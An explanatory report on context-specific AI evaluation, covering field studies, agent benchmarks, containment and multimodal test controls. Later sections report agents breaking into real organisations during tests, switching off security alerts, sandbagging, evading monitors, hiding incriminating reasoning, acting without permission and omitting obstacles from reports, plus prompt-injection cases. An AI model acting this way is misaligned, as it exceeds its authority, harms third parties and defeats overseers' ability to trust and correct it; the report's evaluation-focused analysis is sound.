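The brief's example is a rail company that wants software to rank applicants for the job of controlling train operations. Personnel staff can also ask a chatbot about each applicant. Among other things, the company wants to know whether employees are relying on the tool too much and losing skills, so the construct to measure is over-reliance. This harm could come about because staff are short of time, get used to trusting the top of the list, and see the chatbot's summary before they form their own view. Evaluators therefore need to know how often staff overrule the ranking, in which direction, and whether they read the summary or the application first. A benchmark of the ranking software doesn't provide this information, so the plan needs a field study.

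*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), presented at a 2026 conference, makes context specification the first of six stages. The others are designing the evaluation, running it, analysing the data, explaining the findings to the people who need them, and monitoring. The paper's example is a classroom chatbot, and the concern is that teachers will defer to it. Evaluators would watch how often a teacher checks the chatbot's quizzes against what pupils are supposed to learn, and compare that with quiz results and transcripts. They would also recruit people who don't use AI, whom a study of keen users would miss.

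Neither scheme has a reported trial. The rail company is hypothetical and the classroom is an illustration. Holmes and colleagues call for work in real deployments, where they expect difficulties because many organisations lack the skills for such interviews and their documents are often incomplete or out of date. Schwartz and colleagues admit that CIRCLE is slower and more expensive than automated testing and may be too much for a single team to carry out.

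The idea is plausible, because the medical chatbot trial found faults in the way people used the system, and the benchmarks missed them. Nobody knows whether testers would find more of these faults with a full context brief than through an afternoon's conversation with experienced staff. Researchers could find out by having one team plan its tests with a brief and another without, then counting how many of the faults that appear after release each team had covered.

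### Comparing results from different settings

The more closely a test fits its setting, the harder it is to compare its results with those of other tests. If one bank's assistant scores 96% on the bank's own questions and a rival's scores 92% on different questions, a regulator can't tell from the scores which assistant is better. Singapore AISI lists this as an unsolved problem and wants shared standards for reporting results.

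A partial answer is for organisations to share a core set of tests and add their own. Both banks could run the same few hundred questions under the same conditions and publish those scores separately. IMDA has begun to assemble such a core, but in January 2026 much of it was still in development, including benchmarks on Singapore's law and on content considered harmful there. A benchmark for harmful content in a Western context was ready. IMDA offers no core benchmark for biased decisions or data leaks, because what counts as a failure depends too much on the application.

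CIRCLE proposes sharing constructs and measures as well as questions. For example, two hospitals with different patients could both report what fraction of wrong suggestions staff accepted. Comparing those fractions would be more useful than comparing scores on a common quiz, provided the wrong suggestions were about equally easy to spot at both hospitals.

### One model in three settings

Suppose three organisations build on the same language model. A streaming service uses it to recommend films. A bank uses it to answer customers' questions about their accounts, with permission to read a customer's records but not to move money. A hospital uses it to suggest how urgently each arriving patient needs care, and a nurse makes the decision. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and no organisation has adopted or validated them.

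| | Film adviser | Bank's assistant | Medical triage aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 300 requests, including age ratings and spoilers. Mistakes are cheap and viewers notice most of them. | 1,500 questions, 100 on each of 15 topics, plus questions it should decline. Wrong answers cost money, and staff can check them against written policy. | 3,000 emergencies and 3,000 less urgent cases, with separate scores for patient groups. A missed emergency can be fatal. |
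| Red team | Two days, mostly on children's accounts. Attackers gain little. | Four weeks, with fraud specialists, repeated after major updates. Criminals gain money and personal data. | One week, mainly clinicians who give confusing or incomplete histories, plus a check for staff misuse. Outsiders have no access. |
| Field test | Release to 5% of viewers for two weeks. The service can reverse it at once. | Supervised sessions, including customers with limited English or money troubles, then a small release with staff review. Customers may believe a wrong answer. | Silent trial, then a comparison of nurses with and without the aid, then monitoring of patients' later diagnoses. The result depends on what nurses do with the advice. |

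The benchmark sizes follow from the failure rates each organisation could tolerate. If the film adviser handles 300 requests without a bad failure, its rate of bad failures is probably below 1%. If the triage aid catches all 3,000 emergencies, its miss rate is probably below 0.1%. The less urgent cases test for false alarms.

The bank gets the longest red-team exercise because it has more determined attackers, even though the hospital's mistakes are worse. The hospital gets the longest field test. At a hospital that sees 20 emergencies a day, even a miss rate of 0.1% would mean one missed emergency every 50 days, unless the nurse caught it. Only the comparison with nurses can show how often nurses catch the aid's misses, and whether the aid makes them less careful with patients it rates as safe.

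The film adviser's test plan is small, but it has to cover more than taste in films. Sooner or later a viewer will ask for something to watch because they can't stop thinking about suicide. IMDA treats crisis topics as more severe than others and wants a clear way of handling them. The streaming service therefore needs a few dozen such messages in its tests, with a hard gate, even though they make up a tiny share of its traffic.

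The three organisations don't each have to repeat every test. For example, the developer can test once whether the model can explain how to make a nerve agent. The three organisations then need to check that their own instructions and any retraining haven't weakened the model's safeguards, which is one of IMDA's comparative thresholds.

### Seventeen applications under test

Singapore has tried this kind of testing on real products. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025) describes how IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the foundation, paired 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisations included banks, a hospital and an airport. Sixteen of the applications tested were already in use, seven in trial versions or with a limited group of users. Twelve applications were for internal users, and a person checked the output in twelve.

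Testers used public benchmarks for only five applications, mainly to test for general risks such as toxic content, and red-teamed seven. They more often used test data written for the particular application and simulations of unusual cases, each for nine or ten applications. Inaccuracy was the leading risk, and 15 of the 17 organisations tested for it.

The measures varied with the setting. The makers of a recruitment tool compared how often it favoured applicants of different sexes and races. A bank that uses AI to draft emails to wealthy clients counted invented and contradictory statements, and checked whether the same inputs produced similar drafts. Testers ran thousands of automated attacks on Changi Airport's chatbot, covering six categories of harm, and measured how many requests it refused but should have answered.

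Changi General Hospital's application summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up for each patient. The hospital first planned to compare the final text with an expert's version. Its testers added two checks inside the application. They compared the facts the model had extracted with the correct ones, then used an ordinary program to apply the official guideline to the extracted facts and see what it would recommend. These checks can help testers tell whether the model misread the report or misapplied the guideline. An overall quality score can hide both errors. The foundation points out that a summary of a colonoscopy report might score well but be worthless because it leaves out the number of polyps.

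Thirteen of the 17 participants had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Most testers used only a few hundred cases, because deciding what to test had taken much of the time.

The organisers didn't ask for the test results, so the pilot has no scores to report. It shows that testing companies can design tailored tests for working products within weeks, but it can't show whether those tests predicted how the products behaved afterwards. The participants also had reasons to like the idea, since the testing firms sell the service and some of them wrote parts of the report.

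### When time and money are short

The most common objection to tailored testing is that small organisations can't afford it. Many of the pilot's tests took 50 to 100 hours of work, counting both the organisation's time and the testers', and a few took hundreds. That is a noticeable expense for a shop with six employees, though not for a bank.

INESIA, the French institute, advises starting from the decision that the test will inform. According to AISI, INESIA then recommends light tests to look for signs of a problem worth pursuing, and a plain statement of what the tests left out. Suppose a shop would pay £3,000 for 75 hours of testing at £40 an hour. If there is a 10% chance that the test finds a fault that would otherwise cost £50,000, and the shop would fix it, the test saves £5,000 on average and is worth buying. If the fault would cost only £10,000, the average saving is £1,000, which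 is less than the price of the test, so the shop should run a cheaper one.

IDinsight's *How AI evaluation works in practice* suggests that organisations already do roughly this. Practitioners look for enough clarity, at the right time, to decide whether to continue, adapt or pause, rather than working through every level of evaluation in order.

To save effort, IMDA suggests that an organisation can run a well-chosen part of a benchmark, or run the whole benchmark once and repeat only the prompts that gave borderline results. It should leave those repeats out of its overall failure rate. For organisations that lack the resources to build a benchmark, IMDA suggests red teaming. The AI Verify Foundation also offers a free testing toolkit, Project Moonshot.

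Governments can share the cost too. The US General Services Administration, which runs a platform where federal agencies try out AI models, has brought in NIST's AI centre. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, the centre will help choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal work, and the two bodies will write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. Only agencies would save money if the assessments weren't published, and the administration didn't answer FedScoop's questions about whether it would publish them or about its current methods.

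These replies are good enough for the shop but not for a small clinic that wants the triage aid. A patient there faces as much danger as one at a larger hospital, but if a clinician needs ten minutes to check each of the 6,000 benchmark cases, the work takes 1,000 hours. The clinic would have to rely on tests that the seller or a larger hospital had paid for, and run its own silent trial to catch local faults. If nobody has done those larger tests, the clinic shouldn't use the aid.

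### What European rules require

The European Union's rules link tests to settings, both for developers of models and for providers of whole systems. Developers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones.

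Appendix 3 of that chapter calls for external validity, internal validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is sound for the test as the evaluators ran it, which a faulty answer key would prevent. Reproducibility means others can repeat the evaluation and get consistent results. The appendix also says that elicitation should match both what people trying to misuse the model could achieve and the context in which the developer expects people to use it, including the tools it would have there.

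The AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness and triaging emergency patients. Providers must test each system before release, against measures and thresholds they have set in advance to suit its intended purpose. They must consider foreseeable misuse and possible effects on children and other vulnerable groups. Their test data must reflect the people, places and conditions the system is meant for, as far as its purpose requires, and they must keep monitoring the system after release.

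These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

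Of the three settings in the table, the triage aid would almost certainly count as high-risk and the film adviser would not. The bank's assistant would probably not count as high-risk if it only answered questions, but it would if the bank let it assess whether customers deserve a loan.

Developers rightly say that they can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and the EU's rules don't require them to. The code of practice starts from the uses that a developer plans, is considering or knows about from similar models. The AI Act puts the duties for a high-risk system on whoever provides that system for a stated purpose. This division works only if the model's developer and the system's provider tell each other about tests, updates and failures.

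The organisation that builds a product also can't foresee everything its users will do. Singapore AISI therefore wants testing before release to produce a set of checks for later updates and a list of events that trigger a new assessment. For the film adviser, one trigger could be a rise in the share of conversations that aren't about films. If viewers start asking it about insomnia, the streaming service can block those questions or write tests for them.

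## Agents that act on real systems

A system should also be reassessed when it is given new powers. Suppose the shop connects its refund assistant to the payment system, the order database and an email account, and tells it to work through each day's returns. The assistant is now an agent, a system that uses tools to act over many steps. It reads a message, looks up the order, checks the courier's record, sends £40 and writes to the customer.

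Mistakes are more serious when a model can act. Qi and colleagues point out that a trick that makes a chatbot produce misleading text can make an agent run a program, leak data or do something irreversible. A small early mistake can also affect later steps. If an agent copies the wrong order number at the second step, it may do everything after that correctly and still refund the wrong person.

### Checking what changed

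A benchmark for an agent has to check what the agent did as well as what it wrote. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes how the original OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks, does this. Each task has a written instruction and a saved copy of a whole computer, with particular files and windows open. The agent receives screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard. At the end, a script inspects the computer to determine whether the agent succeeded. Testers can then restore the saved copy and repeat the task from the same starting point.

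For the shop, the script would check that £40 reached the right card and that the database shows the shoes as returned. It should also check that nothing else changed, in case the agent also refunded another order.

Testers need to check an agent's actions as well as the result. An agent could pay the correct refund after reading 20 other customers' records, and the final state of the database would show no error. Testers therefore need a log of every action and a separate count of forbidden ones. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an agent at OpenAI whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent treated security alerts as messages and switched them off, which a script that checked only for sent messages would have missed.

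Red teams have more to attack, because an agent may follow instructions hidden in the material it reads. A dishonest customer could write an instruction to the agent in the "reason for return" box. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed a specially written email to expose sensitive data without the user doing anything. The shop's red team should try attacks through every source of text the agent reads, including attachments and couriers' notes.

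Field tests need a different order of stages, because shadow mode can check little beyond an agent's first action, just as it can check little beyond a chatbot's first reply. The shop could instead increase the agent's powers gradually. At first the agent would propose each payment for staff to approve, then make payments of up to £10 by itself, and later up to £40.

### Twenty steps at 95%

Suppose each step has a 95% chance of going right, independently of the others, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The chance of completing a 20-step task is

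$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

The agent gets 19 steps in 20 right but fails almost two-thirds of its tasks. To complete 95% of its tasks, it would need to get about 99.7% of its steps right.

| Success rate per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | Almost never |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 73% |

The steps in real tasks aren't independent, and agents can fix some of their mistakes. If the agent fixed half of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step would be 97.5%, and it would complete 60% of the 20-step tasks.

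Reliability over repeated runs also matters more than a single success, because the shop would run the agent hundreds of times a day. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs has only a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. A payment sent to a stranger may be impossible to recover, while a customer who gets a confusing reply can ask again. Testers should therefore run each task several times from the same saved state and report the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded in every run.

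### Two ways to score OSWorld 2.0

The last column of the table comes from *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a much harder successor to OSWorld. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 needed 318 actions on average. In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, and react to a new email that arrives while it is working. It also has to notice an inconsistency and ask the user about it. A simulated user answers from a fixed set of facts.

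Tasks have an average of about 27 checks, all applied to the final state of the computer. Testers can count only the tasks in which the agent passes every check, or they can give partial credit. An agent that passes 26 of 27 equally weighted checks scores 96% with partial credit but zero under the stricter method. For accounting work, the stricter score is probably more appropriate if the failed check was on the amount claimed.

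The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on the same benchmark for its newer model and 65.7% for the model before it, GPT-5.6 Sol. These are probably partial-credit scores, because GPT-5.5 fully completed only about 13% of the tasks, and a rise from 13% to 66% with the next model would be extraordinary.

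If Astra's score of 72.6% includes partial credit, the comparable score for Opus 4.8 is 54.8%, about 18 points lower. Comparing Astra's score with Opus 4.8's 20.6% would make Astra seem three and a half times as good.

Nor does a partial-credit score reveal how many tasks an agent finished. Let $c$ be the share of tasks it completes and $u$ its average credit on the rest. The partial-credit score is

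$$c+(1-c)u$$

For Opus 4.8, $u$ works out to about 43%. If Astra also earned 43% on its unfinished tasks, a score of 72.6% would mean it completed about 52% of all tasks. If it earned 60% on its unfinished tasks, it would have completed about 32%.

Even two partial-credit scores may not be comparable, because the agents may have different tools. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets its agent type commands as well as use the mouse, while most of the official baselines don't. It also uses the same language model as the agent, the simulated user and the judge. Checks that need a judge make up about 12% of the total score in OSWorld 2.0, so any bias in the judge could slightly affect the result.

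Most failures in OSWorld 2.0 came from agents forgetting constraints, missing information that arrived partway through a task, guessing when they should have asked, or skipping the final check, rather than from misclicks. Agents spent less than 7% of their budget on finding and repairing their own errors. Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, where the typical task takes a person about two minutes, so a buyer who saw only that score could easily overestimate how well the model would do on tasks that take a person an afternoon.

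### Realism and containment

XLANG Lab and its collaborators built working copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat. Real websites change their layout, block automated visitors and can't be reset after each test run. A mistaken payment on a copy also costs no one any money.

The closer a test comes to real conditions, the more damage an agent can do during it. Sealing the test off from the outside world reduces the danger, but it also removes much of what the agent will encounter after release. This trade-off is most severe in cybersecurity tests, where evaluators may lower a model's safeguards and tell it to attack a practice target. They want the target to be realistic, but a model that mistakes a real company for part of the exercise may attack the company.

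In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in this way broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the models had become focused on solving the evaluation and tried to get information about it. The blogger thezvi writes in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that OpenAI took more than a week to notice, and that nobody was properly supervising the test.

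Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Because of a miscommunication, the test environment had open internet access, in 141,006 runs according to thezvi. In one case the model recognised that the target was real and stopped, and in the other two it carried on. That is about one case per 47,000 runs, so 1,000 supervised runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including one.

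The UK's AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, all in 10 of the runs. Actions in the same run aren't independent, so the share of runs affected, about 8%, is a better basis for a forecast than the count of actions.

OpenAI's agents also accessed websites of US federal agencies and an Australian government health statistics portal without permission, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI had planned to give the Australian agencies a full account after its investigation. It later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings sooner.

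On 20 September another OpenAI agent, which was supposed to be training offline, reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but that OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the training run. An agent that acts every ten seconds can take 900 actions in that time.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It also red-teams the containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sealed environment. It now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools, rather than relying on containment alone.

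These measures reduce the danger, but testers who work only in a sealed environment can't observe how the agents behave on computers connected to the internet, where customers will use them after release.

### Practices for incidents during tests

In October 2026 NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models. They cover agents that undermine their operators' rules or safeguards without being told to. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, reports that the practices fall into five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. The agencies recommend that developers watch for unexpected activity, shut down unwanted behaviour, confirm that containment works before agents resume, and notify the government.

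The agencies adapted these steps from existing guidance on computer security. This makes sense, because the 20 September case was a failure of response more than of detection, and the Australian case was a failure of reporting. Unlike in an ordinary break-in, the agent's developer may be the first to know, and the organisation whose systems the agent entered may not find out until the developer calls.

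The practices are voluntary, so their effect depends on whether developers rehearse them. Before a test, a laboratory could give one person on each shift the authority to stop a run, then stage a false alarm and time the response.

### Models that recognise a test

Containment also makes it easier for a model to recognise that it is in a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It may change how the model behaves, so the results can be misleading even if the scoring is perfect.

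Models could already recognise many tests in 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by Needham and colleagues, who asked nine models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The models also mistook many real conversations for tests.

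In a more recent study, published on 3 November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real cases from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae reports that in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. They may also have recognised some tests without writing it down.

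Suppose, for example, that a model takes forbidden actions in 10% of tasks that it treats as real and 1% of tasks that it treats as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, its measured rate is 0.8 × 1% plus 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. Its rate in real use is 0.1 × 1% plus 0.9 × 10%, or 9.1%. Adding more test tasks would make the 2.8% estimate more precise but no closer to 9.1%.

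Tests can also underestimate how well models behave in real use. All six of OpenAI's models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, perhaps because they misjudged the test's purpose. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the genuine warnings for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they could match the test cases to real ones only roughly, and that six models are too few for firm conclusions.

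More worryingly, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they induced it. Developers therefore can't correct a test score by a fixed amount, since they may not know whether it is too high or too low.

Test scores remain useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that models that did better in the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. A developer can rely on such a test more for choosing between two versions than for predicting how often either will misbehave.

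A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Kumari, Anthropic's 2026 risk report says that a model could hide a dangerous ability so that it is more likely to be released or is monitored less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra could underperform deliberately without its monitors noticing. OpenAI found this in tests where it pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the results show what the model can do rather than what it tends to do.

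More realistic tests help. Williams and colleagues made tests hard to tell from real use by replaying old conversations, but replaying an agent's work is more difficult because testers also have to simulate the replies from its tools. OpenAI warns that models are getting better at spotting inconsistencies in those replies, so newer models may detect a simulation that seemed realistic to older ones.

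Developers therefore have to rely more on monitoring after release, because models are least likely to suspect a test when they are in real use. OpenAI monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. Its monitors read both the model's written reasoning and its actions, but OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A monitor that relies on the reasoning could miss misconduct that is visible in the log of actions. The shop could also hold each refund for an hour so that somebody has time to cancel it.

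### The release that OpenAI stopped

Tests of whether an agent stays within its authority can give conflicting results. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But AFP reports that in AISI's simulations, Astra spontaneously carried out cyberattacks significantly more often than Sol. The two tests used different tasks, so both results can be right, but a buyer who saw only one would get the wrong idea of how the models compare.

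OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because of its internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that the model was less "lazy" than before. However, it fell short on staying within its authority and on telling users what work it had done. Mint adds that it sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe.

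The two findings may be connected, because an agent that doesn't give up easily may also be less likely to stop when it meets an access restriction. A benchmark that counts only finished tasks would reward that persistence and miss the unauthorized access. A bad result stopped the release this time, whereas with the flattering GPT-4o update, testers had doubts but OpenAI had no rule for acting on them.

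OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and its post of 18 November still described the model as held back. Later that month the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access.

According to its system card (OpenAI's report on its safety tests), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". It also showed more signs of being aware that it was being evaluated.

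Leaving out obstacles resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. However, the comparison is between GPT-6.2 and GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be better than GPT-6.1. Outsiders would need GPT-6.1's scores and the passing mark to judge whether OpenAI kept to its standard.

Some outsiders are getting closer access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the two reports it publishes, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues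 that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

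## Images and video

If a shop lets customers send photos and videos of broken goods, its AI assistant needs new tests even if it can't take any new actions. A customer can now send a photo of a cracked kettle instead of describing it, and the assistant can misread the crack, the label or a receipt beside it.

### Fifteen combinations

A model that accepts text, images, audio and video can receive any one of them or any mixture. Each is either present or absent, so leaving out the empty message there are

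$$2^4-1=15$$

combinations. Safety testers then have to cross these with harms and languages. Eight categories of harm and ten languages give a grid of 15 × 8 × 10 = 1,200 cells, and 50 test items in each cell would make 60,000.

Even this count is too low, because several different pictures or recordings can have the same meaning. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) turned 972 harmful requests into 24 variants each, for a total of 23,328 tests even without comparing languages.

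Few developers could build and grade the full grid, so they have to sample it by risk. Suppose the testers decide that three of the harms are the most serious and that most users speak one of two languages.

| Part of the grid | Cells | Items per cell | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravest harms in the two main languages, all 15 combinations | 90 | 50 | 4,500 |
| Everything else | 1,110 | 2 | 2,220 |
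| Total | 1,200 | | 6,720 |

This is 11% of the full test. Two items are too few to show much about a single cell, since a model that fails 20% of the time in that cell has a 64% chance of passing both. But the thinly tested part contains 148 items for each combination of inputs. If the model passes all 148 for a combination, its average failure rate across those cells is probably below about 2%. If it fails one, the testers can write more items for the cells around it.

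The product's limits reduce the testing even more. If the shop's assistant accepts only text and images, three input combinations remain, and the grid shrinks from 1,200 cells to 240.

### Passing a picture test without looking

A benchmark doesn't measure whether a model can interpret images if its questions can be answered from the text alone. For example, a question might describe a 70-year-old heavy smoker who is coughing blood, show a chest X-ray and list four possible diagnoses. A model with some medical knowledge can pick lung cancer without using the X-ray.

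The obvious control for an image benchmark is to ask the same questions without the images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues did this in *Mirage* (2026) with four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six well-known benchmarks. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their scores without the images.

That ratio flatters the blind model a little, because it counts lucky guesses. *VMMU*, a Vietnamese benchmark, shows by how much. *VMMU* (2025) reports that commercial models averaged 51.5% with the pictures withheld, 21.3 points less than with them, while random guessing would earn 25.9%. The models therefore kept 71% of their score. If $a_1$ is accuracy with the picture, $a_0$ accuracy without it and $c$ the score from random guessing, the share kept above chance is

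$$\frac{a_0-c}{a_1-c}=\frac{51.5-25.9}{72.7-25.9}\approx 55\%$$

More than half of what the models achieved beyond guessing still didn't depend on the pictures.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small language model that can't process images on the public practice questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On the hidden test questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. It had presumably learned patterns in how the questions and wrong answers were written. A hospital that bought the software with the highest score on this benchmark could therefore have bought a model that can't process X-rays.

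Some newer tests are much harder to answer without the images. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) test models on things that people infer at a glance, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones. People scored 93.1%, while GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%, and 6.6% with the pictures and videos removed. Models have to write an answer instead of choosing from a list, which makes guessing much harder, and the few correct answers given without the pictures and videos were mostly to questions with two possible answers. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that scores on its basic questions fell by 34 to 61 points without the images, though only open models were tested this way.

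### How to run the control

When a model is tested on picture questions without the pictures, the wording of the prompt affects its score. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the picture was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower than when they sent the question as if the picture were there. Benchmark makers often use the first wording to find questions that don't need a picture, so they may miss some. Testers can easily run both versions and use the higher score.

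*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) adds two more conditions: the picture and answer options without the question, and the options alone. If a model often picks the right answer from the options alone, the wrong answers are probably too easy to spot.

A score close to chance also needs checking, because a model can get one without guessing at random. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the model LLaVA scored 94% on a set of yes/no questions with normal images and 50% with none. Without images, it answered "no" every time, and "no" was the correct answer to half of the questions. It still scored 78% to 88% with partly blacked-out images, so degrading an image is a much weaker control than removing it.

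Testers may want to delete questions that a model can answer without seeing the image. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly this way. This left 240 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, and two other benchmarks also lost about three-quarters of their questions. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

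This filter throws away good questions as well. If three models guess independently on a question with five options, the chance that at least one of them is right is

$$1-0.8^3\approx 49\%$$

so luck alone could remove up to half of the questions that do need the image. The filter also tends to keep questions whose text points to a wrong answer. After filtering, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA with the images, which is worse than the 20% it would get by picking options at random. Asadi and colleagues warn against reading the filtered scores as absolute measures. It is probably safer to keep all the questions and publish both scores, with and without pictures.

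### What video adds

Most models don't watch a video continuously. The software around the model takes still frames from it, and anything that happens between two frames is lost. If an event lasts $d$ seconds in a video of $L$ seconds, and the software takes $n$ evenly spaced frames, the chance that a frame catches the event is about

$$\frac{nd}{L}$$

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose a customer films a faulty kettle for a minute and it sparks for half a second. With 32 frames, the chance that the assistant receives any picture of the spark is 27%. If it then replies that the kettle looks fine, a better model wouldn't help, but more frames would.

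Longer videos make this worse, because the same number of frames has to cover more time. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 benchmarks whose videos average at least five minutes. On 18 of them, the score rose by at least five points when the model received more frames, and on nine it was still rising at 600 frames, the most tried with that model. In a separate comparison, 11 benchmarks gained more from higher resolution than from denser sampling, three gained more from denser sampling, and the rest showed little difference. A published video score therefore means little unless the evaluators also report the number of frames and their resolution.

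A video test should also check whether the order of events matters, as it does when the question is whether the kettle cracked before or after the customer dropped it. *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), a video benchmark about dementia care, sorts its questions by giving each one to GPT-4o with no frames, with one frame, with all the frames shuffled, and with all of them in order. If the model answers correctly with no frames, the question doesn't test vision. If it needs one frame or the shuffled set, the question tests vision but not time. A question tests the sequence of events only if the model needs the ordered frames to get it right. The benchmark repeats each condition five times with the answer options reordered and requires five correct answers, which makes a lucky pass less likely. GPT-4o is an old model, so a stronger one may be able to answer some of the "ordered" questions without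 relying on the order.

*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) turns the same idea into two numbers for a whole benchmark:

$$\text{multi-frame gain}=A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{single}}\qquad \text{order gain}=A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{shuffled}}$$

Suppose a model scores 70% with the full video, 55% with a single frame and 68% with shuffled frames. It gains 15 points from having many frames but only 2 from having them in order. Testers also have to watch for timestamps, because some models receive the time of each frame as text and could use it to put shuffled frames back in order.

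Song and colleagues ran such controls on 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as broken if a model with restricted information scored within five percentage points of a model with the full video. Thirty-five were broken even when the restricted model saw no frames. Some of these were too hard rather than too easy, because even the model with the full video was close to guessing. On the 51 benchmarks where they could compare the same model with ordered and shuffled frames, the model typically kept 96% of its score after shuffling.

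*Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found scores that barely changed when frames were shuffled, and newer benchmarks have not fixed the problem. In the audit by Song and colleagues, the share of benchmarks on which models could score well without any frames rose from 19% of those released up to 2024 to 34% of those released since. They suggest this is because benchmark makers now use language models to write questions, and the text of those questions can give away the answer. *TimeBlind* (2026) shows that better questions are possible. GPT-5 got about half of them right, which is close to chance, when given shuffled frames, one frame or no frames.

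Many benchmark questions also overlap. Song and colleagues estimate that 200 questions from a typical benchmark contain about as much variety as 32 completely different ones.

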